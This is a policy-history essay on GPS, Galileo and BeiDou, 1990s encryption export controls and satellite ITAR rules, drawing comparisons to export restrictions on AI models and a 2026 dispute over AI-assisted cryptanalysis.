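In March 1996 President Clinton promised to end Selective Availability by 2006, and he ended it on 1 May 2000. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) gave the expected improvement in accuracy as from 100 metres to 12 metres, 95 percent of the time. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said that the change would have minimal impact on national security, partly because the United States had shown that it could deny the signal in a single region. The military could jam GPS around a battlefield without disrupting it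 elsewhere.

Competition also mattered. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that American officials feared the blurring would encourage other countries to build their own systems. Europe's plan for one, called Galileo, was part of the reason they ended the blurring early, which gave civilian GPS users everywhere a better signal years before Galileo had a satellite in orbit.

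Afterwards the government tried to reassure users. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Interagency GPS Executive Board repeated in *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* that the United States had "no intent to ever use SA again". The same notice pointed out that GPS remained under US military command. The statement was not binding, and a president could have reversed it quickly. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature at all. The Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites* describes this as making the 2000 decision permanent. That promise was much easier to believe, but it came nine years after Europe had decided to go ahead with its own system.

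### Galileo and the 2004 settlement

The European Union decided in 1998 to pursue its own satellite navigation system, according to an American fact sheet in Times Higher Education's *U.S.-EU Summit*. Supporters said Europe could not depend on a foreign military system that its owner might switch off. French president Jacques Chirac warned that without the new system, Galileo, Europe would become an "American vassal". Lewis puts the chance of the United States cutting off Europe at zero. American officials found Europe's explanation so hard to believe that they suspected the real motive was commercial advantage or some control over American military operations.

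They also had a serious technical objection to Galileo, whose planned signals would share frequencies with M-code, a new encrypted signal for American forces. In a war, the Americans would want to jam an enemy's satellite navigation while using their own, but jamming Galileo would jam M-code as well. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to his counterparts in the fifteen EU countries asking them to keep Galileo off those frequencies. Lewis thinks the letter may have backfired, because it looked heavy-handed and most European defence ministries had little say over civilian projects.

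The United States first argued that Galileo was unnecessary, then that it should be a subordinate part of GPS. In 2003 it accepted that it could not stop the project and bargained over compatibility. Under an agreement signed on 26 June 2004, Europe would protect M-code, and in exchange the United States would adopt the European design for a shared civilian signal, so that one receiver could easily use both systems.

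The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011) took effect in December 2011, according to the United Nations treaty record. It forbids either side to restrict civilian users' access "except for reasons of national security". It also bars the two systems from interfering with each other, except locally in areas of military operations. Each side therefore remained free to deny the signal in the circumstances that worried the other most, even under a formal agreement between allies.

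Galileo was slow and expensive to build. Its planners expected it to start in 2008 under a private operator that would soon make money. A consultants' study for the EU forecast about $13 billion in income by 2020. In 2007 the private consortium withdrew, and the EU took on the full cost. It budgeted €3.4 billion for satellite navigation between 2007 and 2013 and about €7 billion for the following seven years, including a smaller system that corrects GPS signals over Europe. Galileo began its first services in December 2016.

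### BeiDou and the lost missiles

In March 1996, during a crisis with Taiwan, China fired three missiles into the sea near the Taiwanese port of Keelung. In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a South China Morning Post article, Chan quotes a retired senior officer who said that the first missile hit its target but "we lost track of the second and the third". The officer blamed the United States for denying China access to GPS, and said that the humiliation led China to build its own global system, BeiDou.

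The evidence for this is poor, since it comes from one unnamed man speaking years later. The article also blames the 1996 crisis on a statement about "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president did not make until 1999. Later versions sound more authoritative without adding evidence. For example, *PNT, Sovereignty, & BeiDou Genesis* (2023), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, presents the claim as something "China said".

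The American government states in its *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS* that it has never deactivated the system since declaring it operational in 1995, and that an interruption would have been obvious to the millions of people who monitor the signal. The government is not a neutral source, but ships and aircraft around Taiwan would have noticed a regional shutdown. Selective Availability was already running in 1996, and an error of 100 metres would not explain a missile's disappearance. Local jamming remains possible, since fewer people would have noticed it. An ordinary fault in the missiles or in the equipment tracking them is also possible.

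BeiDou predates the incident. Chinese engineers proposed a two-satellite system in the 1980s, and the government approved it in 1994. Even if the Americans did jam the signal, the incident could at most have strengthened the case for expanding BeiDou from a regional system into a global one. China launched the first two satellites in 2000, offered service across Asia and the Pacific from 2012 and completed the global system in 2020. Press reports at the time put the cost at around $10 billion.

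The possibility of being denied GPS is enough to make a military rival want its own system. China's military could see this risk without being cut off, because Clinton had announced publicly that the United States could deny GPS in a region, and Taiwan was an obvious place to do it. The Soviet Union had likewise started its own system, GLONASS, in the 1970s, before GPS was finished and without anyone having cut it off.

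### Why allies paid for a second system

Europe's decision to do the same is harder to explain. A customer most needs a sole provider's assurance in a crisis, when the provider may have different interests or a different president. A government that waits for a cut-off before building its own system will also go without for years. Ariane took more than six years from approval to first flight, and Galileo took eighteen from the EU's decision to its first services. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply similar reasoning to national AI plans in *Sovereign by necessity*, since a government can withdraw foreign access to hosted models within days.

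A simple calculation shows why even a small risk can justify the expense. Suppose a second system costs C, brings other benefits worth B, such as jobs and exports, and would prevent a loss of L if the provider cut off access. If p is the chance of a cut-off during the system's lifetime, building it pays when

p × L > C − B

If C is €10 billion, B is €6 billion and L is €100 billion (all invented figures), a 4 percent chance is enough. American officials mostly argued that p was close to zero. They may well have been right about Europe, but that did not settle the question for a government that also wanted B.

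Industrial policy and prestige were clearly motives too, and they complement distrust as an explanation as much as they compete with it. The CIA thought that France and Germany built Symphonie partly to win more of Intelsat's contracts. The non-American share of Intelsat's satellite spending did rise, from nothing on the first generation to at least 28 percent on the fourth. Galileo's supporters promised growth and equal standing with the United States. Military need was a much weaker motive for Galileo, which civilians designed and ran, although it included an encrypted service for governments. Military need was probably the main motive for BeiDou.

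Profit alone cannot explain Galileo, because European governments carried on after the private investors left. By then the governments had spent so much money and political capital that stopping would have been embarrassing, and this may explain their persistence just as well as fear of Washington does. Dependence on GPS isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Canada and Australia relied on it just as heavily and built no global system of their own. Governments that fear being cut off seem to build a rival system only when they also have a space industry to support and partners to share the cost.

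It is also uncertain whether better terms would have stopped Europe from building its own system. American advisers had recommended giving other countries a part in running GPS, which might have made the assurances more convincing. Lewis doubts that this would have been enough, because Europeans so wanted independence for its own sake. The launch conditions look more like an avoidable mistake, because many European governments would have been happy to keep buying American rockets.

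Ariane and Galileo were mild counter-coalitions. Their members were also hedging, since they stayed in Intelsat and NATO and kept using GPS. The duplication also helped ordinary users, whose receivers now work better because they can pick up more satellites. When a fault shut down most of Galileo for about a week in July 2019, phones used the other systems.

The United States lost the power to decide how accurately everyone else could navigate. In March 2026 there were reports that Iran was using BeiDou to aim at American and Israeli targets. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (2026), Todd Humphreys, a satellite navigation engineer, said he would not be surprised if Iranian drones and missiles used BeiDou, though he thought access to its military codes was less likely. He also doubted that BeiDou had any special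 protection against false signals.

American forces kept their encrypted signal, the spectrum around it and the ability to jam other systems near a battlefield. GPS is still free and in almost every phone. The United States also regained its lead in launching satellites, thanks to SpaceX's reusable rockets. In 2024 Europe had to buy two SpaceX launches to put four Galileo satellites into orbit, because Russia had withdrawn its Soyuz rockets after invading Ukraine and the new Ariane 6 rocket was late.

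## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from going abroad. Encryption software is harder to control than rockets or navigation systems, which take a government years and billions of euros to copy, because a good programmer can write it in weeks and anyone can then copy it for free. The United States dropped most of the controls in January 2000, by which time companies in 35 other countries were making encryption products. The controls had also led software companies to build a deliberately weak encryption mode into web browsers and servers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit it.

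### From munition to ordinary export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, can read it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a January 2001 briefing for legislators, the Arms Export Control Act originally covered virtually all encryption as a munition, or military equipment. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that breaks foreign codes. Officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy something equally good elsewhere, and courts could not review their decision to call a product a munition. People inside the United States could use any encryption they liked.

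In the early 1990s, the State Department generally allowed companies to export commercial encryption with 40-bit keys. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could sometimes get the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's method for protecting unclassified data, which had a 56-bit key. As a result, software companies often made two editions. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, had a 128-bit edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else. Many Americans also ended up with the weaker 40-bit edition because it was easier to get.

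President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996, which changed less than it seemed to. Commerce normally had to consider whether similar products were available abroad, but the new rules exempted encryption from that requirement, and the Justice Department gained a vote on policy. The administration wanted "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they agreed to develop it within two years. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the spare keys, and in 1998 the administration dropped the requirement to develop key recovery and allowed 56-bit products to be exported almost anywhere after a single review.

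The rules of 14 January 2000 relaxed the controls much further. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers, and retail products to anyone, except in seven countries that the United States classed as sponsors of terrorism. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that then handled licences, lists the controls that remained: a review before sale, reports afterwards, and a licensing process that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

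### Books, disks and the courts

Under the old rules, showing encryption software to a foreigner counted as exporting it. The Congressional Research Service noted that an American could in theory face severe penalties for discussing new work at a conference in the United States if foreigners were present.

The State Department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a book that contained encryption programs, but not a disk with the same programs on it. The makers of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, used this distinction to export their source code. They published it as a set of books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

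Other programmers argued that the licensing rules violated their freedom of speech. Judges were divided, mostly over whether source code was expression or a working tool. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that decision a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did, which left the constitutional question open. Developers of AI models would probably have a weaker claim than Bernstein, because people don't read a model's billions of weights to learn from each other, as programmers do with source code.

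### How weak a 40-bit key was

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, or about 72 quadrillion.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message that Netscape's export edition had encrypted. It took about eight days on some 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours in July 1998. That machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in

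1.1 trillion ÷ 90 billion ≈ 12 seconds.

At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take more than 100 billion billion years. Encryption with 40-bit keys was already weak when the government chose that limit, and it became weaker every year as computers improved. Any fixed technical threshold becomes outdated in the same way, including one based on the number of operations used to train an AI model.

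### What foreigners could buy instead

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the whole policy. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, led the committee, which included lawyers, intelligence professionals and computer scientists. It concluded that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. It advised the government to allow exports of DES and to relax the remaining controls gradually, but not abolish them.

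Three years later, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) gave a better count of foreign products, updating a survey that had been running since 1993. The team, mainly at George Washington University, posted requests on internet forums and mailing lists and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. At least 167 of the products used algorithms with longer keys than DES. The researchers thought foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

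These figures show that a determined buyer could find strong encryption outside the United States. They are a poor measure of how many people used it, because a program with ten customers counts as much as one with ten million. The earlier survey had also found 963 American products, more than all the foreign ones combined. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in 1996 found that American companies still dominated the world software market. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, helped fund the 1999 survey.

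It is harder to say how much of the foreign industry the controls created. The best example of a company they helped is Brokat, a German firm that Hoffman and colleagues describe. It entered the market by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market. By then encryption brought in 10 percent or less of its revenue, so restricting one feature had helped a competitor enter a much larger business. Some foreign companies also advertised that American products came with red tape and weak security.

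The controls also affected where programmers wrote encryption software. Two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote the free encryption library that became OpenSSL, which much of the web later relied on. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, hired them for a new Australian subsidiary in 1999. American volunteers had to be careful about contributing to such projects, and Hecker (2000) wrote *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* as a guide for those who wanted to take part.

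Still, much of this would have happened anyway. The web was growing quickly, and most of the new products in the 1999 survey were for communications, such as secure email. In 2016, long after the main controls had ended, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and two colleagues counted 865 encryption products worldwide and found that about two thirds came from outside the United States. Evidently, foreign companies would make encryption even without American restrictions. The United States also kept its lead in software, despite industry's warnings. Brokat went bankrupt in 2001, and American companies still make the main browsers. However, the government may have prevented greater losses by relaxing its rules when it did.

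The university's own page on the 1999 survey, CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, says it "arguably" led to changes in the controls. The administration announced its new policy three months after Congress heard the findings. But Congress was already considering bills to loosen the rules, and the Bernstein decision had come a month before the survey.

### The weak mode that stayed behind

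Web servers in the 1990s had to work with American and foreign browsers, so they supported both strong encryption and a weaker "export-grade" mode. After January 2000, hardly anyone needed the weak mode, but many programmers and website owners left it in place.

In March 2015 a team of French and American researchers announced a flaw that became known as FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could make some browsers accept the export-grade mode, even though the browser and the server both supported strong encryption. The user would see no warning. The weak mode used a 512-bit RSA key. RSA needs much longer keys than DES because attackers can break it faster than by trying every possible key. By 2015 breaking a 512-bit RSA key took several hours and cost about $100 in rented computing.

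University of Michigan researchers scanned the web and found that 36.7 percent of encrypted sites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak mode. Among the million most popular domains, the figure was 9.6 percent. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable. In May 2015 another team announced Logjam, a similar flaw in a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 percent of the top million domains. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime number in their calculations, so an attacker could do the slow part of the work once and reuse the result against all of them.

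The export rules were only partly to blame. Companies kept the weak mode for fifteen years after the rules changed, though nothing required them to, and FREAK also depended on programming errors in the browsers. Software makers fixed both flaws quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals exploited either on a large scale. But the weak mode existed because of the rules, and by 2015 it endangered Americans as much as foreigners. Governments would have to consider the same risk with "export-grade" AI models.

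### Did the controls preserve intelligence?

The NSA could tolerate some use of strong encryption as long as most of the people it listened to did not use it, and people mostly use whatever comes with their software. The Commerce and NSA study found that export controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose programs. Industry regarded this as damage, but it benefited an agency that reads foreign messages. An official who relied on an ordinary browser got only 40-bit encryption, even though a careful spy could buy one of the 167 strong products.

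The United States was also less alone in controlling encryption exports than critics implied. The same study found that every country that was a major producer of commercial encryption restricted exports to some extent. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which their earlier rules had not covered.

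How much intelligence the controls preserved is secret. Perhaps the best outside evidence is the National Research Council's advice, because 13 of the committee's 16 members received classified briefings before giving it. The committee recommended relaxing the controls but not ending them, so its members probably thought the controls had some value but had not learned of enormous benefits.

The controls may also have delayed strong encryption as the default, but probably not by long. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection did not reach half until around the beginning of 2017, seventeen years after the rules changed. Certificates cost money, encryption slowed servers and few customers asked for it. These obstacles probably mattered more than export licences. But even a few years' delay could have been valuable to the NSA.

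### How far model weights resemble encryption

Published weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that one country's restrictions are therefore unlikely to contain them, and PGP's history supports the argument.

A rival AI model is harder to make than rival encryption software was. Small companies in Estonia and Iceland could sell encryption because the mathematics was public and the programs were short. The cost of training leading AI models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running them. A government that restricts a frontier model therefore faces far fewer foreign suppliers than the United States did in 1999. However, a single foreign supplier is enough to undermine the restriction if it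 publishes its weights, as Chinese companies do.

AI models also differ from encryption in how much computing power they need. A 1990s home computer could run 128-bit encryption as easily as 40-bit. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, almost ninety times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most users of such a model must rent or buy specialised hardware, which governments can regulate. This is much less true of smaller models, which Gomes notes can run on consumer computers with freely available tools.

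Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, so the 1990s limits directly weakened the security of innocent customers. An AI model that can find flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, so the case for restricting it is stronger than it was for encryption.

### The 2026 dispute over AI and code breaking

In 2026 the American government again tried to limit the spread of cryptographic knowledge, this time to keep encryption strong. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the successor to DES. Neither affected systems in use.

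More serious findings followed. On 2 December the NSA said in a notice that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems already in use. It urged operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to resist future quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the notice. Officials saw no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

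Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 and did not announce a pause in research.

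However, unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it is unclear whether all three companies complied. The Reuters sources added that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings, but it was unclear whether these would become formal rules.

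American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, VandeHei reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the government should decide who sees such research. Delay is especially valuable here because, as the NSA warned, adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Moving to new encryption cannot protect messages already collected, but many of the secrets in them will matter less each year.

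Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, made the case against slowing research the day before the joint statement, which cites her. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but does not believe that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument reflects a common view among cryptographers that people should trust a system only after many experts have tried to break it. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.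 Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

The experience of the 1990s supports Soghoian's prediction, but a temporary secret could still be useful. The old controls had to work indefinitely, whereas these weaknesses need to stay secret mainly until organisations have changed their encryption. The secret may not last that long. If a Chinese laboratory is 90 days behind and looks for the weaknesses, it could find them in early 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems. A laboratory that is generally 90 days behind won't necessarily repeat a particular discovery in that time, but anyone who has read the public warnings knows that there are weaknesses to find.

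Keeping the details of a known weakness secret is much easier to defend than stopping the research. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the leading post-quantum methods. Goldwasser says the new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems. A long pause would leave American laboratories testing post-quantum methods less just as the government urges everyone to adopt them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had argued in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because engineers can still choose different replacement methods before the whole internet depends on them.

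## Export limits on satellites and armed drones

The United States tightened its export controls on satellites while it was relaxing those on encryption. From March 1999 it licensed the export of every commercial satellite, and almost every part made for one, as if it were a weapon. A European company responded by advertising a satellite as free of controlled American parts, and American manufacturers lost some of their share of the world market, though people still dispute how much. In the 2010s the United States also refused to sell large armed drones to most countries that asked, and several of them bought Chinese drones instead. The main harm from the satellite rules was lost sales, but by refusing to sell drones the United States also lost some influence over how other countries use them.

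### Two failed launches in China

The United States began letting its companies launch satellites on Chinese rockets in 1988. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress required the president to declare that each launch was in the national interest. In January 1995 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying a satellite made by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another crashed just after lift-off while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral.

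Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover further launches. In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) describes how the Chinese launch company set up a review committee with engineers from Loral, Hughes and European aerospace firms, but nobody from the American government. The companies had permission to discuss the satellite, but not the rocket. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a government study of the American space industry, the committee disputed the Chinese findings and suggested two other possible faults. The Defense Department concluded that this very likely led Chinese engineers to the real fault. The advice may also have helped China's missile programme.

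In Public Law 105-261 (1998), Congress moved "all satellites and related items" from the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses to the Munitions List, which the State Department runs. Many accounts attribute this to the Cox Report, the result of a congressional investigation into China's acquisition of American technology. But Congress passed the law in the autumn of 1998, before the investigators had finished, though the same allegations prompted both the law and the investigation. President Clinton (1998) signed the law but promised to limit the damage to legitimate exports. He could not move satellites back, because the law had taken away the president's power to do so.

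It is still unclear how much China gained. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, mentions at least three classified studies that reportedly found harm to American security, and notes 28 successful Chinese launches in a row after the 1996 failure. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that later inquiries found no significant help to China's nuclear weapons. Both findings could be true, since a more reliable rocket does not improve the warhead. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, for $32 million in 2003.

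The engineers had broken an existing rule, because advice about the rocket needed a State Department licence even before 1999. Congress put the satellites under the State Department as well, though it could have enforced that rule better instead.

### How one part could control a whole satellite

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical advice as well as goods. According to *ITAR Reform*, a guide by the law firm Milbank, any foreign product that contains an ITAR part is also subject to ITAR. The maker of a French satellite with a single controlled American chip therefore needed American permission to export the satellite, and could not launch it on a Chinese rocket at all.

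The United States treated even ordinary parts as munitions if a company had modified them in any way for a commercial satellite. No other country with a space industry went this far, officials told Congress in the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). One American firm turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not work out whether the rules covered them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Even an American satellite on an American rocket for an American customer needed an export licence, because insurers have to see technical details and European companies provided more than 70 percent of the insurance for such launches (Mowry, *A Strangled Industry*, 2000).

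Companies lost more foreign sales to licensing delays than to refusals. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the State Department denied fewer than 1 percent of applications between 2003 and 2006, but companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those years, mainly because licences took so long. The lost sales equalled about 17 percent of what they did sell abroad. Approval for an agreement to share technical information with a foreign customer took over three months on average. Intelsat, by then one of the world's largest buyers of satellites, said it was prepared to choose a foreign manufacturer "at a slightly higher price" because it had trouble getting basic information from American bidders.

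### The "ITAR-free" satellite

In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing a satellite without ITAR-controlled parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets without the American paperwork. The first one was launched from China in April 2005. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Alcatel's share of the world market rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, although the company also sold satellites with ITAR-controlled parts.

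Some European parts makers gained too. After the European Space Agency reportedly spent a year studying the effects of ITAR, French components replaced American ones in a star tracker, a camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, 128 of the 3,780 organisations that replied said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors, though only 995 of the 3,780 exported space products under the controls.

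However, the "ITAR-free" satellites did contain American parts. In 2007 Alcatel's space business became part of the Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space, which relied on its American suppliers to say which US department controlled each part. In July 2013 the State Department accused one of these suppliers, Aeroflex, of 158 violations, according to the trade publication SpaceNews. Aeroflex had customised 100 chips for Thales Alenia's Spacebus 4000 satellite and shipped them to France between 2001 and 2003, and China later launched them. Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million, with half suspended to reflect what the company had already spent on better compliance.

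Thales Alenia had said earlier that year that it was giving up the line because the State Department was trying to bring every nut and bolt under ITAR. SpaceNews reported that in August the company reversed its position and said American suppliers had been mislabelling parts since about 2000. The suppliers had some grounds for their labels. A lawyer writing on Export Law Blog pointed out that the published rule covered chips with all five listed characteristics. Aeroflex's chips had only one, and the Commerce Department had apparently agreed that they were ordinary goods. The State Department relied on another clause, about parts designed or modified specifically for spacecraft. The lawyer thought this clause covered the customised chips but probably not most of the others.

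The best-known foreign substitute had thus depended on American chips all along, and the State Department's investigation of its suppliers helped to end it. A government that controls a component can keep some power over foreign products long after its own manufacturers have lost the sale. This power had limits, though, as China was already exporting its own communications satellite, the DFH-4, to Nigeria and Venezuela.

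### How much of the market American companies lost

Marion Blakey, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, told Congress that the American share of the satellite export market had fallen from about 70 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005 (SatNews, 2009). This is the most dramatic of the published figures, which count different things and vary widely.

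| Source | What it counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatNews | Satellite export market | 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) |
| Mowry | New orders for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (mid-2000s) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
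| Air Force Research Laboratory | All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because American and European manufacturers competed mainly over geostationary satellites, which are large, expensive and stay above one point on the equator. The broader counts include dozens of small satellites that American companies built in the late 1990s for two telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Once these networks were in orbit, the American share would have fallen whatever the export rules were.

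Even the last row does not compare satellites ordered before and after the change. Manufacturers usually deliver a satellite two or three years after the order, and the statistics go by launch date. Hoffner points out that many of the satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 were therefore ordered before 1996, when satellites were also under ITAR. American companies had dominated the market under that older version of the rules, though the 1999 law was stricter in some ways. For example, it required them to pay for government monitoring whenever they launched a satellite outside NATO and a few other allied countries.

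Orders respond faster than launches, but there are so few that a handful can change market shares substantially. According to the industry study obtained by the Los Angeles Times, California's manufacturers announced 16 orders for geostationary satellites in 1998 and 13 in 2000, while European orders rose from 6 to 16. Counting only these two groups, California's share fell from 73 percent to 45 percent, although its companies had only three fewer orders. Export rules may well explain some of the ten extra European orders. The Space Review reports that Intelsat, Telesat Canada and Arabsat all chose the European manufacturer Astrium in these years at least partly because of ITAR. The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites.

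Demand for satellites collapsed after 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, and this made things worse. A slump can reduce every manufacturer's sales without changing their market shares, but this one hit American manufacturers harder because Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and another American network, Teledesic, cancelled its satellites.

The companies' own estimates of lost sales offer a rough check. Between 2002 and 2006 American manufacturers earned an average of $4.2 billion a year from satellites, or 42 percent of a world market of about $10 billion. They and the rest of the space industry reported losing about $0.6 billion a year to ITAR. If all of that had been satellite sales that went to foreign competitors, the American share without ITAR would have been

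(4.2 + 0.6) ÷ 10 = 48 percent.

This accounts for only 6 points of the 21-point fall in revenue share. The companies could not count customers who never asked them for a quote, but they also had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted the rules relaxed.

Industry estimates of the total loss vary just as widely. The Aerospace Industries Association put it at $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, according to Breaking Defense. The association's *Engine for Growth* (2017) puts it at almost $9 billion, assuming American companies would otherwise have kept their average share of 78 percent. That assumption is generous, since Europe had wanted its own space industry at least since it built the Ariane rocket. The same report cites a fall in the American share of satellite components from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 2000, but most of that period came before the new rules.

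Hoffner's best evidence is that the American share recovered while ITAR still applied, reaching 69 percent in 2013. The Aerospace Industries Association replies that a production backlog at Thales Alenia probably caused a jump in 2012. Figures for single years are unreliable. In 2016, for example, the American share looked unusually high because a SpaceX rocket exploded and delayed the launch of several European satellites. American companies probably lost nearly all their Chinese customers and a modest number of orders elsewhere because of ITAR, but ITAR cannot explain a fall in the American share from 70 percent to 25 percent.

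### The 2014 reform

In 2012, the US Departments of Defense and State concluded that treating widely available satellites as munitions brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". They still wanted some control, because a country with little experience in space could use such satellites for basic military communications, surveillance or jamming. They also noted that, beyond any lost sales, the United States learns less about what other countries are building when foreign customers avoid American parts. Similarly, an AI provider can no longer observe users who switch to downloaded models.

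Congress returned the decision to the president in a law that took effect in January 2013, and the new rules followed in 2014. The items that moved back to the Commerce Department included certain communications and imaging satellites and planetary probes, according to the law firm Skadden (2014). Helping a foreign company investigate a launch failure, as Loral and Hughes had done in the 1990s, stayed under ITAR, according to another legal briefing, *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites*. The law also preserved the effective ban on exports to China, according to SpaceNews, and even a foreign satellite with a trivial American part could not be sent there.

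Nobody seems to have measured how much the ban slowed China. Chinese rockets had carried out 7 of Iridium's 21 launches in the late 1990s. The ban kept American satellites off these rockets, which deprived China's launch industry of money and contact with American engineers. Hoffner recommends studying the ban's effect on Chinese progress before changing the rules again.

The limits on imaging satellites also remained strict. From January 2017, ITAR applied to cameras with an aperture of at least 0.5 metres, up from 0.35. The Aerospace Industries Association reports that American companies had asked for a 1.1-metre threshold and complained that a British company had built a satellite with a 0.6-metre aperture for Turkey as early as 2003.

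### A missile agreement that covered drones

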